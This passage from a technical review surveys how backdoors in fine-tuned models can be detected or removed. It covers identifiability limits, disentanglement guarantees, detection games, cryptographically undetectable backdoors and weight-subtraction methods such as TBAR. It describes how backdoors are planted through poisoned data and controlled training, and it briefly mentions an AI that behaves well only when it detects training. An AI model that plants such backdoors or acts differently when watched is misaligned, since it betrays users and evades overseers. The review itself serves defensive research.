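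They also built the two cases out of coloured handwritten digits. Shape determined the label in one dataset and colour did in the other. In the test images, they reversed the other feature's usual relation to the label. A method that tried to infer the two sources from the pooled data scored 67.2% when shape was the wanted feature and 17.8% when colour was, because it had a built-in bias that happened to suit the shape dataset. A method that was given the source of each image did reasonably well on both, but the pooled data don't include that information.

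The argument implies that every algorithm fails on some dataset, but not that it fails on the datasets people actually have. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) analyses the worst case for a detector that has to decide whether a training set contains poison. The detector is given the exact distribution of clean data, which the clinic lacks. If a data point can take infinitely many values, then for every such detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than guessing.

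If the data can take only finitely many values, the training set needed for a given error rate grows roughly as the square root of the number of values. For texts of only ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, with clean and poisoned distributions that share up to half of their probability, the team's formula gives a requirement of more than 10²³ training examples for an error rate of 10%. The number is so large because the detector must work for every possible distribution, including many that look nothing like language.

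The limit disappears if clean and poisoned data never overlap. The clinic's backdoor comes close to this, because no doctor or patient would type the odd token. But to use this fully, the clinic would need to know exactly what doctors and patients do type. A hat on a cat is a harder case, because clean photographs of cats in hats also exist.

Even when the data contain the answer, finding it may take too long. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, construct problems that an exhaustive search can solve with a moderate amount of data but that no fast algorithm can solve, if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. This is also a worst-case result, so it does not show that ordinary backdoors are hard to find.

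### Which dependence, and which dependence is unwanted

A defender does not know which feature a behaviour depends on or which of the model's dependences are unwanted, and these two unknowns are easy to confuse.

The clinic's data do not determine whether the token also triggers harmful answers to legal questions, but the finished model will either give such answers or not. Someone who suspects the token can test this by adding it to a legal question. Training examples in the empty cell would also help by ruling out some of the rules that the model could otherwise learn.

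Even complete knowledge of the distribution would not determine which behaviour is unwanted. Suppose the clinic knew the exact frequency of every question and answer. It would know that harmful advice follows the odd token, but it could not tell from the frequencies that this is a fault. In Lin and colleagues' example, the wanted feature is the one that causes the label, which is at least a fact about the world. That criterion doesn't help much with a backdoor, because the attacker deliberately wrote answers that depend on the token.

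Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that researchers rarely use a formal causal definition when they call a correlation spurious. They judge it by whether it is relevant to the task, whether it holds in new data, whether a person would use it, or whether it does harm. One of their examples is a network that was meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays but relied on a metal marker that technicians place on the patient. That correlation seems to fail all four tests, but others can pass some and fail the rest. The clinic's backdoor would hold in new data from the same poisoned source, but it would still fail the harm test because it harms patients.

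So the clinic needs a judgement from outside the data, though perhaps only a limited one. A doctor who reads a single poisoned answer can tell that the advice is dangerous, but not whether it came from the odd token, some other feature of the question, or an ordinary mistake.

### From hidden factors to mechanisms in a network

The theorem of Locatello and colleagues is about hidden factors behind observations, and applying it to mechanisms in a network is an analogy. It therefore does not imply that nobody can identify the mechanism of a backdoor inside a trained network.

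The analogy does not fully apply to a defender who has the network's weights. Nobody can inspect or change the factors that produced a collection of photographs, but this defender can read every weight, compute every activation and alter either. In the Gaussian example, the two pairs of axes are equivalent because an observer has only the cloud of points. In a trained network, later layers may respond strongly to one direction in the activations and hardly at all to another, and the defender can measure the difference.

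Even full access to a network doesn't guarantee a single explanation of its behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) extend the idea of identifiability to explanations of networks, explicitly by analogy. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Many different parts of this network could reproduce its behaviour perfectly on their own, and each part allowed several interpretations. Different algorithms also passed the standard causal test, in which researchers change an internal value and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

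This is direct evidence about networks, but only tiny ones computing simple logical functions. It also sets a stricter standard than a defender needs. The clinic wants an edit that removes the backdoor and keeps the skill, and if several edits would do that, it doesn't have to know which explanation is true. Méloux and colleagues discuss accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. But if several parts of a network can each produce the backdoor behaviour, disabling one may leave the others working.

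The best reply to all these impossibility results is that the theorems ignore the structure of real data and real networks. Locatello and colleagues accept this and ask only that researchers state which structure they rely on. Some of this structure clearly exists. The model trained on a's and b's favoured one rule over others that fit equally well, and the strongest-feature assumption held in seven of eight experiments without adjustment. Cryptographic constructions are the extreme case. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) show that someone who controls training can plant a backdoor that leaves no statistical trace in the weights. However, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) gives conditions under which a defender can reconstruct a backdoor planted through training labels.

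Ordinary fine-tuning seems to leave traces too. Khilar read trigger words from the weights of small models and used the same method to decide whether a model had a backdoor at all. He set the alarm threshold at the highest score among a group of clean models, and every backdoored model in the study exceeded it. But two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate also exceeded it, by 5% and 6%. The threshold was reliable only for clean models trained in similar ways, and changing one setting was enough to make it fail. Khilar recommends a normalised score for this reason. Other defences may have the same weakness unnoticed, because almost all of them are tested only on models that contain a backdoor, as Pichler and colleagues observe.

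## Assumptions and labels that make separation possible

Observations alone cannot separate hidden factors, but a little extra information can. The clinic could get this information from a doctor who marks harmful answers or from a security bulletin that names the unusual token. These are not equally useful, and the theory describes the difference fairly precisely.

### What labels, pairs and rankings guarantee

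Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, study a learner that receives some information about the hidden factors along with the observations. The learner trains a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers (called coordinates) into an observation such as a picture. Training continues until the generated data, including the extra information, have the same distribution as the real data.

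Suppose the factors are size, shape and colour, and the first coordinate is meant to control size. The team splits disentanglement into two properties:

- **Consistency:** while the first coordinate stays fixed, the size never changes, whatever the other coordinates do.
- **Restrictiveness:** when only the first coordinate changes, nothing except the size changes.

Let z₁ be the first coordinate, z₂ all the others, and g the generator. Let e₁ read the true size from an observation and e₂ read everything else. A prime marks a second, independent draw. Consistency and restrictiveness then mean, in that order,

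E‖e₁(g(z₁, z₂)) − e₁(g(z₁, z₂′))‖² = 0

E‖e₂(g(z₁, z₂)) − e₂(g(z₁′, z₂))‖² = 0

A defender needs a coordinate for harmfulness that is both restrictive and consistent. Turning down a coordinate that is not restrictive may also damage medical skill, and turning down one that is not consistent may leave some answers harmful.

Shu and colleagues prove that labels, matched pairs and rankings each guarantee consistency for a factor, but that none of them guarantees restrictiveness. Labels give the factor's value in each observation, as when the doctor marks every answer harmful or harmless. Matched pairs are observations known to share the factor's value, though the value itself isn't given. Rankings show which of two observations has more of the factor.

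A small example shows what can go wrong with labels. Let h = 1 if an answer is harmful and k = 1 if it is competent, and suppose that h and k are independent and each equals 1 half the time. A generator could use these two coordinates:

a = h

b = 1 if h and k differ, and 0 otherwise

The coordinate a agrees with every label, and a and b are independent and evenly split, just like h and k, so nothing in training rules out this generator. But changing a from 1 to 0 in a competent, harmful answer (a = 1, b = 0) makes the answer incompetent as well as harmless.

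Pairs that differ only in harmfulness rule this generator out, because changing a alone would change competence, which stays the same in every real pair. Shu and colleagues call these change pairs and show that they guarantee restrictiveness. Change pairs alone don't guarantee consistency, because they would allow a generator with the roles reversed, where a encodes whether h and k differ and b = k. Changing a now affects only the harm, but a = 0 means "harmless" for incompetent answers and "harmful" for competent ones. Labels rule out this second generator, so together with change pairs they guarantee full disentanglement of the factor.

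The same prompt with and without a trigger is a change pair. If a defender adds the odd token to one of the clinic's questions, the original and the new prompt are a matched pair for topic, language and every other factor except the trigger. A defender who knows the trigger can make such a pair from every prompt she has. She also has labels, because she knows which prompt in each pair contains the token. The doctor who only marks harmful answers has labels but no pairs, so the doctor has consistency without restrictiveness.

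The guarantees assume that every factor can be recovered from the observation and that training matches the distribution exactly. They also assume that any observed combination of factors can be reached from any other by changing one factor at a time, without passing through a combination that never occurs. The clinic's data satisfy this last assumption, because we can remove the token from a medical question and then change the topic. They would not satisfy it if a supplier's software had stamped the token on every medical question and on nothing else.

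The theorem also concerns a generator trained for the purpose, whereas the clinic has a finished language model. Shu and colleagues also define matching properties for encoders, which turn observations into coordinates, and pairs are enough to test for these properties. This test carries over most directly to the clinic's model. A defender who thinks she has found the part of the activations that represents "everything but the trigger" can add the trigger token to many prompts and see whether that part changes.

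In practice, labels often achieve more than the theorem guarantees. Across 864 models trained on pictures of simple three-dimensional scenes, consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated, although each model's training targeted only one of them. The team attributes this correlation to inductive bias and thinks it led earlier researchers to believe that labels were sufficient. The correlation does not always hold. In an older collection of models, the team found one with a coordinate that fixed an object's colour but also changed other properties, such as the object's type.

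### Separating one block from the rest

The clinic only needs to separate the trigger from French grammar and pharmacology, which can stay mixed with each other. Results showing that one group of factors can be separated from the rest are called block identifiability results.

Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, compare the two goals. (CRL is causal representation learning, which allows hidden variables to influence one another.) Let z be the true variables and ẑ the learner's estimates. Separating everything means that, after some reordering of the estimates,

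ẑ_i = φ_i(z_i) for every i

where each φ_i is an invertible function. Separating a block B requires only

ẑ_B = φ(z_B)

The estimated block then contains all the information in the true block and nothing from outside it, but the variables inside it may remain mixed.

The learner has data from several environments, which differ because someone has intervened on some of the hidden variables. In the general non-linear setting, earlier proofs that separate every variable make six assumptions:

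1. Each intervention changes the behaviour of exactly one variable.
2. The intervention cuts that variable off from its usual causes.
3. Interventions come in pairs that target the same variable.
4. The two interventions in a pair have sufficiently different effects.
5. The samples in each environment are independent.
6. The learner knows the number of hidden variables.

Acartürk and colleagues keep the last two and replace the first four with two conditions on the interventions as a group. The first, ancestral closure, is that no variable outside the block influences a variable inside it. The second is that the interventions together shift the distribution in enough different directions. To state this, they take the gradient of the log-density in each environment, subtract the gradient in the unaltered environment, and put the differences side by side as the columns of a matrix D(z). The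 condition is

rank D(z) = number of variables in B, for almost every z

A single intervention may now change several variables at once, and it need not cut them off from their causes.

If the block contains only the trigger, one intervention can be enough, such as a second set of prompts in which the token is more common. Ancestral closure is harder to satisfy with the clinic's own data because the attacker put the token only in medical questions, so the topic influences whether the token appears. Adding the topic to the block would satisfy the condition, but the block would then contain both the trigger and the subject of the skill. A defender who knows the trigger can avoid this by collecting her own prompts and inserting the token at random. Even then, the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because it assumes variables that vary smoothly, whereas a token is either present or absent.

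The guarantee also ensures only that the estimated block depends on the true block alone. The remaining coordinates may depend on the true block too. In Shu and colleagues' terms, this is consistency without restrictiveness, so changing the trigger's block could still disturb the skill. A defender would still want prompts with and without the trigger.

The paper's experiments estimate the six joint angles of a simulated robot arm from images. When all six usual assumptions held, the method used no labels in training and was about as accurate as a supervised one trained on roughly 6,500 labelled poses. A later experiment used continuous video, which broke all six assumptions and both replacement conditions. With 32 coordinates, the chosen block explained 61% of the variation in the joint angles, compared with 23% without the term that encourages block structure. All 32 coordinates together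 explained 67%.

This is encouraging for the method's robustness. But only the joint angles varied in these images, so the experiment couldn't show whether the block would also absorb a second factor that a defender wants to keep.

### A game between attacker and defender

A defender who cannot isolate the trigger inside the model might still recognise it when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this task as a game. It is played with a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1 to each input:

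1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but the probability that it differs from f on a random input may be at most ε.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with the trigger x*. She must say which.

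The defender can read the function's full description and run it on as many random inputs as she likes, but she never sees f and f* side by side.

The random trigger in step 2 makes defence possible. Suppose every function in F gives 1 for exactly one of a million inputs and 0 for the rest. If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing f, they could pick the function that gives 1 at the trigger, and an f* that gives 1 at some other random input. Whichever way the coin landed, the defender would receive a function that gives 1 at a random input, together with a second, unrelated input, so she could only guess which case she was in.

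Under the actual rules, the attacker must fix f before the trigger x* is chosen at random. f then almost certainly gives 0 at x*, so f* must give 1 there. The defender can report a backdoor whenever the function gives 1 for the input she receives. She will almost never be wrong, because a random input has only a one-in-a-million chance of being the one where f gives 1.

For a general class, the defender's best guaranteed probability of winning is

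max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class F is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in F can give every possible combination of answers. Θ means "up to a constant factor", and the formula holds as VC(F) becomes large.

The defender does this by relearning the function. She runs the suspect function on a random sample of inputs, uses the results to predict its output on the given input, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most predictions differ from the function's actual output, she reports a backdoor. Each sample must be large enough for good predictions but small enough that it usually misses the inputs where f and f* differ.

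Take VC(F) = 1,000 and ε = one in a million. Following the proof, the defender uses samples of about 200,000 inputs. Each sample has at most a 20% chance of including an input where f* differs from f. With enough repetitions, she raises a false alarm at most about 1% of the time and misses a trigger at most about 2% of the time, so she wins at least 98.5% of games. The guarantee weakens quickly as the backdoor affects more inputs:

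| Backdoor changes at most | Guaranteed chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 input in 1,000,000 | about 98.5% |
| 1 input in 100,000 | about 85% |
| 1 input in 10,000 | 50%, no better than guessing |

These figures use the constants in the proof, and a better analysis might improve them somewhat. The general pattern would remain, because Christiano and colleagues also prove that no defender can beat the formula by more than a constant factor.

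The defence works at run time and does not edit any weights. If the clinic could use it, the model would keep all its medical French, and the skill would be affected only when the defence wrongly flagged an honest question. The backdoor would also remain in the model, and could still be triggered by anyone who used the model without the defence.

The main obstacle to applying the theorem is that real attackers don't choose their triggers at random. The clinic's attacker picked a token that no doctor or patient would type. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in the case that interests them most, an AI system that learns to behave well only when it detects signs of training, since that trigger isn't chosen at random either.

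The relearning method also takes exponential time in general. It becomes practical for classes that an efficient algorithm can learn, and some classes allow a much faster defence. For decision trees of moderate size, with all inputs equally likely, the defender only has to count the tests on the path from the top of the tree to the answer. Random inputs rarely reach the end of a very long branch, so a long branch suggests a trigger. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence mechanistic because it depends on how the function computed its answer. They have few other examples of such defences.

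### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some repairs work whether or not the model has a backdoor, so the defender doesn't need to check for one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their introductory example is a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after division by n. The program gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the defender picks a random number u and computes

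C(x, +, y) = P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u))

This gives the right answer if P makes no mistakes, because (x + u) + (y − u) = x + y. With n = 100, x = 37, y = 45 and u = 80, the first step gives 17, the second gives 65, and their sum is 82, which is 37 + 45. All three uses of P are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the defender repeats the calculation with new values of u and takes the most common answer, the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of repetitions.

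Suppose an attacker has changed P so that it always gives a wrong answer to 37 + 45. The corrected program runs P on that exact question only rarely, such as when u is 0, so the wrong answer has almost no effect on the vote. The correction works even though the defender never learns of the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. Whatever model the attacker supplies, the repaired model must be accurate on the task and practically the same as one from a clean source the defender chooses. That source could be honest training, so the definition is closer to matching a clean retrain than to neutralising a trigger. The accuracy requirement applies to the task the model was trained for, so it covers a skill learned alongside the backdoor if that skill is the task.

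They prove that such repairs exist for three classes of function:

- **Fourier-heavy functions.** Any function of yes-or-no inputs is a weighted sum of simple parity patterns, each of which depends on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". In a Fourier-heavy function, every pattern that contributes at all has a weight above some minimum. The class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. The defender finds the important patterns by querying the suspect model, then estimates their weights afresh from trusted examples. This produces a complete clean model.
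- **Linear functions.** To repair the answer for one input, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through it, asks the model about both, and extends the line through the two answers. She repeats this and takes the median.
- **Polynomial functions.** The method is the same, with more points on each line and a curve in place of the straight line.

For linear and polynomial functions, the defender repairs one answer at a time, which can take far less computation than retraining. The basic linear method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables, n. However, the model's ordinary answers must be accurate to within δ/(20n) for the repaired answer to be accurate to within δ.

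All these proofs require the true answers to be close to a function in the class, and ordinary inputs to be spread evenly over their range. The suspect model must also be accurate on most inputs, which the defender can check with a few labelled examples. The first two conditions are real restrictions. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the data can have any distribution, a defender who can only query the model has no general way to repair it more efficiently than by learning the task from scratch.

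Their attacker is more realistic than the one in Christiano and colleagues' game because it can choose which input to corrupt but not the task. However, the repair depends on a rule that links the answer to one question with the answers to other, random questions. Addition and low-degree polynomials have such a rule, but none is known for tasks like giving medical advice in French.

### What cryptography rules out

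Some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved two such results about classifiers. The first covers any classifier, when the defender can only query it. If secure digital signatures exist, the defender cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The second holds even when the defender can read all the weights and training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of network built on random features. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, or about patterns hidden in random data, are hard.

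Christiano and colleagues show that a defender can fail even when she is given the trigger. They assume that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist, and that indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program scrambling, is possible. Under these assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing in their game when F contains all circuits of moderate size. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact kind of obfuscation, but that trained networks could well be obfuscated in a looser sense.

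*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers pre-trained image classifiers of types used in practice. Its proof assumes that detecting a sparse pattern in noise, a standard statistical problem, is hard. Three existing detectors did only slightly better than chance against the paper's backdoors. Fine-tuning sometimes lowered the attack success rate, but not reliably.

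Bogdanov and colleagues go further in one respect, since even unlimited computing power would not reveal their backdoors. However, their result requires a fixed random first layer, and their backdoor, unlike the clinic's, lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. They also discuss earlier work that extends undetectable backdoors to language models, but it relies on obfuscation and they consider it far from practical.

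All these attackers control the training or the finished weights, whereas the clinic's attacker only slipped 100 examples into a dataset. The 2022 paper suggests that poisoned data would probably leave traces that existing methods can find, so its impossibility results have little bearing on the clinic's problem. They matter more to the hospital that downloads a model from someone it doesn't trust.

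A backdoor may be removable even if it is undetectable, because a defender can apply the same removal procedure to backdoored and clean models without telling them apart, as with the addition program. Restoring θ₀, the weights from before the fine-tune, also requires no detection, but it loses the skill.

If a backdoor is undetectable, an efficient repair cannot reduce ordinary accuracy much more in backdoored models than in clean ones, because anyone could then detect the backdoor by applying the repair and measuring the drop in accuracy. A researcher could therefore estimate how much the repair weakens a skill by testing it on clean models trained in the same way. She still could not measure the attack success rate without the trigger, so her confidence that the repair worked would have to come from a proof or from tests on other backdoors.

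In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues considered three ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them, and each has a weakness. The model's owner can require proof that the provider ran the training correctly, but this is much harder if the provider also designed the training. She can fine-tune the model a little more, but they prove that some backdoors persist. She can also add random noise to each input, which works if she knows how large a change the trigger makes. However, an attacker who knows what noise she will use can design a trigger that still works, and enough noise to stop every trigger might make the model useless.

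The table compares the positive results with what a defender of a fine-tuned language model is likely to have.

| Assumption or information | What it guarantees | Is it plausible for a fine-tuned language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels or rankings for one factor, such as harmfulness | Consistency: fixing the coordinate fixes the factor, but changing it may also affect the skill | People can often supply the labels. The theorem covers a generator trained for the purpose, not an existing model. |
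| The same prompts with and without the trigger, with labels | Consistency and restrictiveness for the trigger | Only if the defender knows the trigger. The same limit on the theorem applies. |
| Varied interventions on a block that no outside variable influences | The estimated block contains the true block and nothing else | Partly. A defender who knows the trigger can insert it at random, but a token does not vary smoothly. |
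| A randomly chosen trigger and a backdoor that changes very few answers, relative to the flexibility of the class | Detection of the trigger at run time, with no change to the weights | Unlikely. Attackers choose their triggers, and large models are very flexible. |
| A task close to a Fourier-heavy, linear or polynomial function, with evenly spread inputs | Removal without detection, with accuracy on the task preserved | No. Language tasks have no known structure of this kind. |

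## Subtracting a backdoor from a model's weights

Language tasks lack the structure that the proofs of safe removal require, but trained networks may have a different useful structure, because learning different abilities often changes the weights in different directions. If the weight change from the clinic's fine-tune, θ − θ₀, is roughly a skill part plus a backdoor part, a defender who can estimate the backdoor part can subtract it and keep the rest.

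### Task vectors and weight disentanglement

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before training on a task:

τ = θ_after − θ₀

The task vector τ contains one number for every weight in the model. Adding τ to the original model's weights gives it the task's skill, and adding the vectors of two tasks often gives it both skills. Subtracting τ usually makes the model worse at the task than it was before.

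Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested how selectively subtraction removes a skill from CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with short text descriptions. They fine-tuned separate copies on eight tasks, such as recognising car models, handwritten digits and satellite images. Subtracting a task's vector from the smallest original model cut average accuracy on that task from 48.4% to 24.0%. They chose the size of the subtraction to keep about 95% of the model's original accuracy on ImageNet, their control, which fell from 63.4% to 60.7%. In the largest model, average accuracy on the target task fell further, from 64.4% to 18.0%.

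They argue that this arithmetic works only if the model has a property they call weight disentanglement. Let f(x; θ) be the output of a model with weights θ for input x, and let D_t be the set of inputs that belong to task t. No input may belong to two tasks. The numbers α_t set how much of each task vector to add. The model is weight disentangled if

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + … + g_T(x; α_Tτ_T)

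where g_t is zero for every input outside D_t, and g₀ is zero for every input inside any of these sets.

The left side is the model with any mixture of task vectors added. On the right, g_t is the contribution of task t, which depends only on that task's vector and must be zero on inputs from outside the task. The remaining term, g₀, is the original model's behaviour, which applies only to inputs that belong to no task. A satellite image therefore gets the same answer whether or not the model also contains the digit vector. The definition requires neither that outputs change in proportion to the vectors nor that any of the answers be correct.

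Real models satisfy the definition only approximately. For two tasks, the disentanglement error measures the shortfall:

ξ(α₁, α₂) = Σ_{t=1,2} E_{x∼μ_t} [ dist( f(x; θ₀ + α_tτ_t), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) ) ]

Here μ_t is the distribution of inputs for task t, and dist is 1 if the two models predict different classes and 0 if they agree. Each term is the share of one task's inputs on which adding the other task's vector changes the prediction. If the satellite vector changes 3% of digit predictions and the digit vector changes 2% of satellite predictions, the error is 0.05. In CLIP the error was small near θ₀ and grew when the scales α₁ and α₂ exceeded 1.

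The property seems to come from pretraining. Networks that started from random weights averaged 48.5% accuracy on single tasks, but adding their eight vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as an untrained network. How pretraining produces the property is still an open question, according to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025). *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) partly answers it by proving that a certain internal specialisation is sufficient for weight disentanglement and also makes weight vectors orthogonal (at right angles to one another). In the same paper, training that encourages orthogonality improved several task arithmetic methods.

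### Estimating the trigger vector

Each of the eight tasks had its own fine-tune, so its vector was easy to compute. The clinic had only one fine-tune for both the skill and the backdoor. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, propose a way to estimate the backdoor's share, which they call TBAR (trigger removal by backdoor arithmetic). They treat ordinary inputs and triggered inputs as two tasks, which cannot overlap because an input either contains the trigger or does not. A defender who knows the trigger then takes these steps:

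1. Collect a forget set made up only of triggered inputs, each paired with the attacker's chosen output.
2. Fine-tune the backdoored model θ on this set, which trains the backdoor further. Call the result θ⁺.
3. Compute the trigger vector τ_t = θ⁺ − θ.
4. Subtract a multiple of it from the backdoored model: θ′ = θ − ατ_t.
5. Choose α by trying several values on validation examples.

The method needs neither θ₀ nor the original training data, so a hospital that has read about the odd token in a security bulletin could try it. The hospital would still need validation questions in medical French to measure how much of that skill the model loses at each value of α.

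In the main experiments, the team fine-tuned CLIP's image network on three datasets: SUN397 (photographs of scenes), CIFAR100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and a subset of ImageNet. They poisoned 3% of each training set with one of three triggers. BadNet pastes a small square of noise at a random position, Blended mixes faint noise into the whole image, and WaNet warps the image slightly. All poisoned images in a dataset were given the same wrong label, "river" for SUN397 and "orange" for the other two. The forget set contained 2,000 triggered images that the model had not trained on.

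Subtraction reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from more than 91% to less than 2% in all nine combinations of dataset and trigger. Clean accuracy in these experiments measures the co-learned skill, because the model learned to classify each dataset in the same fine-tune that installed the backdoor. The paper also reports CLIP's accuracy before the fine-tune, which is needed to compute retained gain, the share of the fine-tune's improvement that remains after the backdoor is removed.

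| Dataset | Trigger | Accuracy before fine-tune | After fine-tune | After subtraction | Share of accuracy kept | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | BadNet | 61.46 | 74.43 | 70.68 | 95% | 71% |
| SUN397 | Blended | 61.46 | 74.72 | 73.36 | 98% | 90% |
| SUN397 | WaNet | 61.46 | 74.71 | 73.31 | 98% | 89% |
| CIFAR100 | BadNet | 62.46 | 88.77 | 85.61 | 96% | 88% |
| CIFAR100 | Blended | 62.46 | 88.71 | 85.17 | 96% | 87% |
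| CIFAR100 | WaNet | 62.46 | 88.66 | 87.61 | 99% | 96% |
| ImageNet | BadNet | 59.58 | 67.23 | 63.85 | 95% | 56% |
| ImageNet | Blended | 59.58 | 67.50 | 66.06 | 98% | 82% |
| ImageNet | WaNet | 59.58 | 67.64 | 65.77 | 97% | 77% |

Abdelraheem and colleagues' headline figure is that TBAR keeps 96% of clean accuracy on average, including some experiments outside these nine rows. Across the nine rows, it keeps an average of 97% of clean accuracy but only 82% of the gain from fine-tuning. These two percentages differ most for BadNet on ImageNet. CLIP already classified 59.58% of the images correctly, so fine-tuning added just 7.65 percentage points. TBAR loses 3.38 of those points, which is 5% of the total accuracy and 44% of the gain.

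Small differences between the ImageNet rows mean little, because accuracy after removing WaNet varied by about 1.2 points between runs, or 15% of the gain. The BadNet figure is more reliable, since accuracy varied by only 0.3 points. A convolutional version of CLIP lost more on SUN397, where removing BadNet cut accuracy from 76.99% to 67.48%. The paper gives no starting accuracy for that model, but the 9.5-point loss is most of what fine-tuning added in the SUN397 rows above.

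The scale α also affects the skill more than the usual figures show. With WaNet, changing α by 10% in either direction left ASR close to zero, but ImageNet accuracy was 66.09% at the lower value and 65.42% at the higher one, so retained gain was 81% and 72% respectively. A defender who wants to keep the skill should use the smallest subtraction that stops the backdoor.

Abdelraheem and colleagues also took the trigger vector from a backdoored ImageNet model and subtracted it from models that had learned other datasets with the same trigger. ASR fell to about 5% or less every time, which suggests that a trigger changes the weights of different models in similar ways. But a vector from another model can remove much more than the trigger. For Blended on SUN397, accuracy fell from 74.81% to 62.91%. The paper reports this as keeping 84% of clean accuracy, but the original model, θ₀, already scored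 61.46%. Only 11% of the gain from training on SUN397 remained, so the result was little better than going back to θ₀. For WaNet on SUN397, 92% of the gain remained.

### When the defender does not know the trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot build the forget set, so the team combined TBAR with DECREE, a method that searches for a small image pattern that makes a suspect network produce nearly the same output for every picture. This pattern often works like the real trigger. The team added it to clean images and used them, labelled with the class the model then predicted, as a substitute forget set.

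For this experiment they fine-tuned all of CLIP on 500,000 captioned pictures, 1,500 of them poisoned so that the trigger would make the model answer "banana". They measured ImageNet accuracy, which fine-tuning had lowered from 63.3% to about 61.5%. Since fine-tuning had not improved this accuracy, the results concern only whether the model kept its general ability, not whether it kept a newly learned skill.

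| Trigger | ASR before removal | ASR and accuracy, trigger known | ASR and accuracy, trigger reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 84.5% | 0.4%, 59.3% | 0.3%, 60.3% |
| Blended | 99.7% | 0.1%, 60.5% | 0.9%, 55.6% |
| WaNet | 93.1% | 0.1%, 60.1% | 0.6%, 56.9% |

TBAR preserved general ability better than the usual alternative, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pictures. Fine-tuning left accuracy at about 48% to 52% for the same three triggers and also damaged unrelated abilities. One such defence cut the BadNet model's accuracy on CIFAR100 from 63.8% to 48.4%, while TBAR with the known trigger left it at 63.9%.

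Reconstructing the trigger did not always succeed. DECREE failed to detect BadCLIP, a patch that its designers had optimised against CLIP, so the method could not be applied. In a larger CLIP model, BadNet still worked on 15% of images after removal. For another trigger, a faint wave pattern, the reconstructed patch made both the backdoored model and the clean original answer "television". The team found the real target, "banana", by comparing the two models' scores for every class, which a defender with only the backdoored model could not do.

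The stopping rule would also put a co-learned skill at risk. Since the defender cannot measure the true ASR, the team kept increasing α for a while after the reconstructed trigger stopped working, as long as clean accuracy stayed above 90% of its value in the backdoored model. For the BadNet model in the previous table that had learned ImageNet, this rule would allow accuracy to fall to 60.5%, a retained gain of 12%. A defender who has θ₀ could instead set a minimum retained gain.

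Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, tried to avoid reconstruction. Their defender plants a simple backdoor of her own, with a white square as the trigger, computes its vector and subtracts that vector from a model that may contain a different backdoor. They tested this in model merging, which combines several fine-tuned models by averaging their weights. One of the ten models in each merger had a backdoor whose trigger was designed to exploit weaknesses already present in the original CLIP.

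The generic vector lowered ASR from 27% to 21% on CIFAR100 and from 84% to 67% on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Against a strengthened attack, ASR barely fell, from 97% to 95% and from 99.99% to 99.83%. Accuracy on the task the models had learned fell by less than one point, but in most cases the backdoor remained. Averaging alone was enough to remove an ordinary BadNet backdoor, which worked on only about 0.2% of images after merging with nine clean models. However, a defender with nine clean models that have the same skill could use one of them instead.

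### Are the skill and the backdoor really separate directions?

Abdelraheem and colleagues conclude that the skill and the backdoor occupy separate directions in the weights. To compute the disentanglement error, they needed a vector for the clean task as well as one for the trigger. They defined it as whatever remained of the total change:

τ_c = (θ − θ₀) − ατ_t

By this definition, τ_c and ατ_t add up to the total change for any τ_t, even random noise, so the sum is not evidence that training produced two separate parts. The evidence has to come from the error, which was low over a broad region around θ₀.

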